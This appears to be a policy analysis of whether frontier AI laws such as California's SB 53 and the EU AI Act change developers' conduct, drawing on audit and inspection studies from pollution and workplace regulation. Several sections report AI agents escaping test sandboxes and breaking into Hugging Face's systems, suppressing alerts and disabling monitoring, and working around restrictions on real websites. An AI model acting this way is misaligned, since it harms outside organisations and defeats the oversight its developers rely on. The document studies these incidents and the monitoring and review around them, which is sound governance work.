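| How many incidents happened? | Incidents that no victim or journalist noticed | The cases that companies or victims disclosed |
| Where was the EU affected? | Which organisations, and when the developer knew | Partial accounts |
| Do models run in environments they cannot break out of? | How staff had set up the test computers | General descriptions in company reports |
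| How have risk assessment, security and safety practices changed? | Dated changes in what staff do | Announcements |

The companies still write these answers themselves. Uuk describes an open letter that complains that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission can already do some of this verification by asking for the records behind an answer or by evaluating the model. It could also ask all the developers the same questions again in a year, giving it a before-and-after comparison of internal practice that no outsider could make. The public may see little of this, because the Commission must protect business secrets.

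The answers could also help estimate the chance of detection. If a developer lists 12 incidents and the AI Office had known of four, the office had been detecting at most a third of them. Incidents that outsiders discover on their own provide a check on the developer's list. Cornelißen reports that researchers published evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. The AI Office can look for that attack in OpenAI's reply. If it is missing, OpenAI either did not know about it or left it out, and its count of other incidents is probably also too low.

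## Checking frontier developers' safety commitments against their conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the AI Office in private, so outsiders must judge their conduct starting from what the companies publish. Most large developers publish a safety framework, and a researcher can compare its promises with what the company did afterwards. It is much harder to tell whether a law influenced that conduct, because many of the frameworks are older than the laws.

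Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

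The companies' practices also shaped the laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice and two voluntary frameworks. It found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice had become law. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement from the final text. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. A law that resembles existing practice can have near-perfect compliance on its first day without changing what developers do.

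Such a law could still stop companies from abandoning what they already do, in which case the leading developers' promises would hold steady after January 2026. It could also bring in companies that had lagged behind, which would then start to catch up.

### Separate documents for the law

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic said this would be its framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

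Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* dates a similar split by OpenAI to 28 May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI has also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

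Companies have good reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework SB 53 requires. They can use the voluntary policy to try out ideas that might not work, which they may hesitate to do in the legal framework, where each missed promise could cost up to $1 million. But SB 53's duty to follow a framework covers only the legal one, so a researcher who finds a broken promise has to check which document it came from before calling it a violation.

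**What OpenAI's legal document added.** The table compares it with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

| | Voluntary framework (2025) | Legal framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Manipulation of people | No longer a risk category | A risk category, with an approach that OpenAI calls exploratory |
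| Higher tiers for biological and chemical weapons | Helping a novice make a known weapon, or an expert develop a new one | Nearly the same wording |

The law almost certainly explains the first two differences. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from SB 53, and the EU's code requires developers to consider harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own list a year earlier.

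So far, the changes are more visible in OpenAI's document than in how it tests its models. OpenAI made its definition of severe harm far broader but hardly changed the tiers that trigger extra safeguards against weapons. It could reply that the same tier suits both definitions, since a novice who succeeds in making a biological weapon might kill fifty people or many thousands. The company writes that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation, the new category, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

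The promises with fixed intervals in OpenAI's legal document concern the framework itself and the reports on individual models. The company will publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, reassess it at least every 12 months, and consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Its promises about conduct are looser. It "may solicit" outside experts' views and applies "appropriate" safeguards. It makes one firm promise about conduct, which is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, partly by what it calls a holistic judgment, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken this promise.

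The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and another five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 2025 text required a set of safeguards for a model that reached a given level of capability. Version 3.0, the February 2026 edition, moved its notes on these levels to an appendix. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with external review.

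The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sees this as part of a wider retreat. Its latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. In December, it had argued that the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Anthropic did publish each new version, but the law did not require it to keep its promises. SB 53 does not cover voluntary policies, and it lets a developer weaken even the framework the law requires if the developer publishes the change and a justification.

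Whether the new policy is weaker overall is debatable. Replacing a promise to pause with a promise to report appears to move towards paper compliance, because the new promise governs documents rather than conduct. But a company under commercial pressure might never have kept the promise to pause, while a risk report that outsiders review every few months makes it more accountable. Settling the question requires evidence of what the company did when its models approached a threshold, which the wording of the two versions cannot provide.

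### Scores for keeping promises

The best-known attempt to score companies on their promises predates the state laws. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering subjects such as outside testing, security and watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

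Companies scored lowest on securing model weights against theft. The average was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%. The rubric gave no credit for measures that companies kept secret, and companies have reasons not to describe their security in public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. In this milder version of the null compliance that researchers found in New York, outsiders know that a company made the promise but can't tell whether it kept it.

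The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies twice a year, so it can show change sooner. Its finding about promises to pause concerns what companies say they would do in a situation most of them have not publicly faced. A company can weaken such a promise and go on testing as before, or leave it in place and ignore it when the situation arises. A researcher who uses the index to study a law should therefore separate the grades for promises from the grades for actions.

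### What the developers did

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Before the law, some developers published late. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published a safety report together with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but it had usually done so for major models before the law. An effect of the law on timing could therefore appear only at companies that used to publish late.

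In October 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect, METR, an outside research group that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for possible future duties under the company's own policy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has voluntary agreements to test new models before release.

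Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it extended access to about 150 more organisations for defensive security work on 2 June and launched Mythos 5 for vetted partners a week later. On 12 June the federal government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable, and Anthropic suspended access.

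OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August, after the model reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the work would resume once the company had stronger security controls, and that OpenAI said improving its security had taken "substantial engineering work". Safety frameworks promise this kind of response, in which managers hold work back because of a test result even though doing so burdens the company.

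OpenAI's legal framework states that models run in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with limited internet access by default. Less than two months after it was published, models under test escaped from such an environment through a flaw in the one internal service they could reach, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had still kept its promise in the literal sense, because the models were in a sandbox with no open route to the internet. The promise doesn't specify how well the sandbox must work, so OpenAI can comply with it even when the sandbox fails.

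The table compares five developers on some of these points.

| Developer | Took part in METR's early 2026 assessment | Agreement on US government testing | Weakened or dropped a promise to pause, according to the index | Had disclosed a containment failure by late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
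| Meta | Yes | Not listed | Yes | No |
| xAI | Not listed | Yes | Not named | No |

The last two columns could mislead. xAI may be absent from the list of weakened promises only because it had promised less. As KQED points out, companies that have disclosed no containment failures may still have had some. Ranking developers by disclosed failures would therefore put the two most open companies at the bottom.

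### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it announced that the model was its first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

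OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety group had found that this model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

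The Midas Project disputed both parts of this answer. It argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

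Whether the framework required the safeguards depends on its wording on the day of the release, which anyone can read. Establishing whether the model had long-range autonomy would take test results and evidence of what the internal safety group saw, which the Attorney General could demand but a watchdog cannot. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. SB 53 also makes an exception for good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, so genuine ambiguity would help OpenAI defend its statements about compliance.

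Because of the law, criticism that would have been an embarrassment in 2025 was an allegation of a punishable offence in 2026. But OpenAI's only visible response was to explain what its words meant. The legal framework it published that May has no equivalent of the disputed rule, though it has its own tiers for loss of control. OpenAI may have planned that document long before the dispute, since EU enforcement was due to begin in August. Still, such an allegation would have given a developer good reason to word its next legal promises more loosely.

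### California's suit against OpenAI

The reporting rules in California's SB 53 did not clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face. According to KQED, the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A model's deception of its developer can also count without any injury if it materially increases catastrophic risk, but not in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applied.

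The public learned of the incident quickly, mainly because Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. If the models had broken into an organisation with weaker monitoring, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have known.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisances that long predates AI. It does not cite SB 53. Because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful practice, a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of such a case. The complaint's opening allegations, however, are that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards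 and endangered people by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment.

California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with redacted messages and material it had already published.

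OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against instructions. He added that the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

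The suit cannot have caused those changes, because they came before it. The investigation behind it might have contributed, since the subpoenas went out earlier and a company that expects a lawsuit has an incentive to fix things it will have to explain in court. But the incident alone is enough to explain the changes. It harmed another company, drew worldwide attention and exposed a flaw that could also have let models damage OpenAI's own systems. A researcher would need OpenAI's internal records from July to credit the law with more, as these might show whether engineers had started the repairs before the lawyers became involved.

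The figure of more than 80 losses of control is easier to attribute because, if the complaint is accurate, OpenAI gave it to the Attorney General's office during a legal investigation. It is well above the handful of cases that the company had described publicly. But it is hard to interpret without a definition of "losing control", which could cover anything from an agent that ignored an instruction to one that attacked another company.

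Bonta's use of a broad law against deceptive practices resembles the approach that the privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study credited with changing American companies. Under such a law, promises in a voluntary framework can have legal consequences even though SB 53 doesn't oblige anyone to keep them. Bonta's approach may also discourage openness. Boone reports that he cited OpenAI's own early-October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous.

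That October disclosure also fits SB 53's deception category better than the break-in does, because the agents were in internal use rather than in an evaluation. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, but outsiders cannot tell, since California keeps individual incident reports confidential.

### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across those transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR.

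Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Anthropic had Claude review those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In all four, an evaluation that was supposed to be a simulation had a live internet connection by mistake. The same outside partner had built the evaluations.

Researchers should record both how long a developer takes to discover an incident and how long it then takes to publish it. Anthropic discovered the January incident after about seven months and published it on 9 September, no more than about six weeks later. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records can go years without discovering even the incidents that the law covers, and still not miss the deadline.

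Anthropic changed its procedures in stages. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, in use by August, that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action and alerts a person. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

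No state law required the suspension. Customers are an unlikely cause, because they never use the evaluations and gain nothing directly from the change. The incidents are the most direct explanation, particularly because Anthropic went further in October than in August, which suggests it no longer thought blocking individual actions was enough. Publicity probably also mattered, at least for the timing of the first search. European law is harder to rule out, because the AI Office had asked Anthropic in August whether its models ran in environments they could not escape, and the company may have wanted a better answer.

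The suspension is a real change in conduct, with a significant drawback, because some abilities are hard to measure offline. It could also make results less reliable, since the lack of a working internet connection gives a model one more clue that it is in a test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August risk report concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR published its assessment of that conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They described the report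 as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is unusually useful for separating compliance on paper from substantive compliance. A grader working from the public report would have recorded a long, detailed document with a reassuring conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion but thought it rested largely on a circumstance that Anthropic's safety work had not created and that will no longer hold as models improve.

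METR called its review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

METR had far more access for two documents it published on 5 November about a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report. When a developer rewrites a threshold while its models are close to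 it, researchers should judge the models by both the old and new wording.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other private data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact information that was not public |
| What Anthropic did | Redacted nothing | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

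More access brought more redaction. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where important evidence was missing. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is credible because the evidence that AI is speeding up research consists partly of research results. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, because METR has seen evidence they have not.

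In an earlier review, outside scrutiny coincided with changes to the document itself. METR (2026) assessed the version of Anthropic's sabotage report dated 11 February, received a revised version on 3 March, and expected the public text to be updated to match. But the reviews tend to come too late to affect a release. The October review appeared three months after the date for which it assessed risks.

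No law required any of this. On outside evaluators, SB 53 requires a developer only to disclose how far it used them, and the developer may answer that it used none. Anthropic cited its own policy as the reason for the first exercise in 2025. Illinois's audit law of July 2026 may have encouraged the wider access that METR received that autumn, since a developer that must open its records to an auditor in 2028 gains from practising. The timing fits that explanation, but the summer's incidents could also explain the wider access.

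### Which changes a law explains

The clearest effects of the new laws are on documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both name SB 53 as a reason for their legal frameworks, and OpenAI's broader definition of harm repeats the statute's numbers. SB 53 probably also created a new flow of information. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. The assessments are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether developers file them on time or whether writing them has led anyone to change a model's permissions.

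Most of the known changes in conduct have other explanations.

| Change in 2026 | Best explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits the first release of Mythos | The model's ability to find software flaws | Whether SB 53 made it harder to ignore the company's own policy |
| Anthropic suspends access to Mythos and Fable in June | A federal export-control order | Very little |
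| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | The July break-in and a threshold in OpenAI's own framework | Whether the penalty for breaking a framework influenced managers |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in evaluations | Its own incidents | The influence of the AI Office's questions |

The June suspension is the only one of these that a law clearly caused, and that law was an order to stop rather than a requirement to publish. Anthropic had expanded access to Mythos ten days earlier, so it is hard to believe the company would have withdrawn the model that week without the order.

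The Astra pause, the most interesting of the uncertain cases, had three possible causes, all present in the same month. OpenAI had voluntarily adopted thresholds of this kind before SB 53 existed. The pause also came less than a month after the company acknowledged the break-in. By then, its legal framework included a similar threshold, and ignoring it would have risked a penalty. The minutes of the meeting where managers decided on the pause might show which of these causes were discussed, and a regulator could ask for those minutes.

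There is much less evidence on Google, Meta and xAI, though a law that copies the leaders' practice could most change the companies that had done less. Both examples of late reports in 2025 come from that group. If Google and xAI have published their reports on release day since January 2026, while reports on models below SB 53's computing threshold still come out late, the law would explain the change better than a general improvement in the industry.

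## Which features of a law change conduct

SB 53 may have led Google and xAI to publish their safety reports on time, but that would only be a change in when documents appear. Whether a law can also change how carefully developers test their models depends on its design, including who checks the developers and who pays the checkers. Nobody has run an experiment on these design features in frontier AI, which has few companies and new laws. But governments have used most of them for decades to regulate factories, power plants and other workplaces, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare companies subject to a particular feature with similar companies that were not.

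### Auditors the company does not choose

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether these reports were honest and whether more honest reports would lead factories to pollute less. The fees gave them reason to doubt the reports, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

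The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. With the regulator's help, the researchers put a random half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
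- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Duflo and colleagues measured false reporting by comparing each auditor's reading with the engineers' reading of the same pollutant at the same place. Near the end, they also sent engineers to some plants under the old rules, where the auditors had not expected a check. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants from that final round.

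| | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to engineers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

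Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, including at plants that had never submitted a report, to check whether plants were polluting less as well as reporting more honestly. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

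The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that reduced their pollution were the worst polluters. The regulator rarely took its harshest measures against plants slightly over the limit. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened it with closure or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. Better audits therefore seem to have changed conduct where plants expected the regulator to act on the results.

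The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat visits or the bonuses. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests they mattered. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors and engineers would eventually collude.

Companies elsewhere usually hire their own auditors, as they did under Gujarat's old rules. This was true of every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, and employers in New York City also hire their own bias auditors.

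### Inspections

Regulators usually inspect the workplaces they expect to be dangerous, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces can make inspections appear to cause accidents. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not.

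Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected employers had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The plausible range for the drop in injuries is about 2% to 18%, so its direction is more certain than its size. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' own safety logs. This matters because an inspector may tell an employer to keep a more complete log, which would raise recorded injuries even as the workplace became safer.

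The same researchers later studied a federal inspection programme for workplaces with especially high injury rates (two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9%, and that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

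A similar effect in two programmes makes it unlikely that the California result was due to chance. But workplace inspectors have a long list of known hazards to check for and can order an employer to correct them.

### Duties to plan and manage risk

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) described *management-based regulation*, which requires a company to study its own risks, make a plan to control them, and write its own safety rules. Most regulation instead tells a company which equipment or procedures to use, or sets a result it must achieve.

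American meat processors have to write and follow their own plans for preventing contamination. They identify each point where contamination could enter, set a limit there, monitor it and record what they do when something goes wrong. Government inspectors don't approve the plan beforehand, but they can read the records and test the meat. A safety framework under SB 53 is also a plan the company writes for itself, but no state inspector tests the model.

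Coglianese and Lazer concluded that planning duties suit industries where companies differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure results. A single technical rule would fit few of the companies, and the regulator couldn't easily enforce a target. But people disagree about what good management is, so a regulator may have to get involved at several stages instead of just checking the outcome.

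Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the effect of planning duties in toxic chemical laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. The laws required plants to review their production and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, but let the plants choose the goals. Among just over 31,000 plants nationwide, those under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to change their production in ways that created less waste.

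This is encouraging evidence for safety frameworks, since a duty to plan seems to have changed what companies did. But the plants measured and reported their own releases, and they had to report a chemical only if their use of it passed a threshold. Suppose that threshold is 10,000 pounds a year. A plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 1,900 and no longer has to report. Its recorded releases fall from 2,000 pounds to zero, although its real releases fall by only 100 pounds.

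*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) estimated that such thresholds could explain up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law. Plants in states without such a law could also drop below a threshold, so this would exaggerate the effect Bennear found only if the planning laws led more plants to do so. The state laws on frontier developers have thresholds too, and a developer that trains its models with slightly less than 10^26 operations would disappear from the record in the same way.

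### When companies keep their promises

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used this policy to study when companies keep a promise to police themselves. It covered industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

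Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, and if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it, although they had the most to improve. This evidence is weaker than that from the inspection experiments, because companies chose whether to promise and regulators chose whom to watch.

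Several frontier developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, which resembles the favourable case in the study. But no state inspector visits frontier developers regularly, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Closer supervision can also change what companies report about themselves. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, it could raise or lower reported pollution releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The number of incidents AI developers report could likewise rise or fall if California began to check their reports against internal logs.

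### Disclosure without any other duty

Since 2010, large American power plants have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the federal government, which publishes them. According to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024), the plants that had to report cut their carbon dioxide emission rate by about 7%. The cut was 10% at plants owned by publicly traded companies and 14% at those owned by companies in the S&P 500. Shareholder pressure is a likely reason, since the effect was largest where investors were paying the most attention.

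However, Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang (2021) found that, under the same programme, companies with both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted emissions to the plants that did not have to report. Part of the improvement therefore existed only in the published figures. A frontier developer could do something similar by keeping its riskiest model for internal use, where the public reporting duties are lighter.

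Later research has weakened the evidence for a more famous success. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared. Admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading.

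The power plant result is the better evidence that disclosure can change conduct, but it concerns a number that investors can compare across companies. A safety framework is many pages of prose, so investors cannot rank developers by it unless somebody grades it first. Even then, they would be ranking the developers' documents rather than their conduct.

### Binding standards

A standard with legal force doesn't always change conduct either. *Retrospective analyses are hard* examined limits on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency set under a 1990 law. Pulp and paper mills cut their emissions by less than the agency had predicted. Oil refineries, drug manufacturers and makers of wood furniture made little or no additional reduction in the time they were given to comply.

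The standards may have required little that these plants weren't already doing, as was the case with SB 53 and the leading developers, or the plants may have made changes before the compliance period began.

### The frontier laws compared

The last column of the table shows how well evidence from other industries supports each feature.

| Feature | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Causal evidence elsewhere |
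|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides coverage | The developer at first, using thresholds for computing power and revenue | As in California | As in California | The developer notifies the Commission, which can also designate a model itself | Some: thresholds distort what companies report |
| Content standard | The developer writes its own framework on listed topics | As in California, but "in detail" | The developer's own framework, from 2028 | Duties in the Act, with more detail in the code | Moderate for planning duties, mixed for fixed standards |
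| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028; the developer hires the auditor | No yearly audit; the code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the developer selects them | Strong, but for auditors the company neither chooses nor pays |
| Regulator's routine access | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports | Incident reports; the auditor sees unredacted documents | Documents on request, and if necessary source code and model weights | Strong for actual inspections |
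| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | None |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Indirect, from Gujarat |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for staff who work on safety | At least the state's general law | At least the state's general law | EU whistleblower rules | Some, for cash rewards |

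The evidence on whistleblowers comes from accounting. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) found that fraud became less likely at companies newly exposed to a federal programme that pays people who report it. The frontier laws protect staff from retaliation but don't pay them, and in such a small industry an engineer who reports an employer may struggle to find another job.

Illinois has the only yearly audit in the table, but its auditors will face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's did under the old rules. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The legislature could still change this before the first audits in 2028, for example by charging every large developer a fee and having a state agency choose the auditors.

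The EU has the strongest powers of access, but so far the Commission has mostly asked questions in writing. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of visits that took place, and a power that the Commission seldom uses may have much less effect.

The penalties also differ in severity. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only if it earns more than $500 million a year. Fines could add up if a developer broke several rules at once, and it could lose customers if it were publicly found to have lied about safety, but the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the value of an earlier release.

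### How well the evidence transfers to frontier AI

**Few companies would need audits.** Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and dozens of audit firms. If six AI developers needed an audit each year and engineers repeated 20% of the audits, the engineers would check about one developer a year. Repeating part of every audit would make more sense. Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder, because few firms can audit a frontier model and some may already work for the developers. An auditor may need months to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

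One advantage of a small industry is that a regulator can inspect every company in it. California's safety agency could visit only a tiny share of workplaces each year, but a handful of inspectors could visit every frontier developer several times a year.

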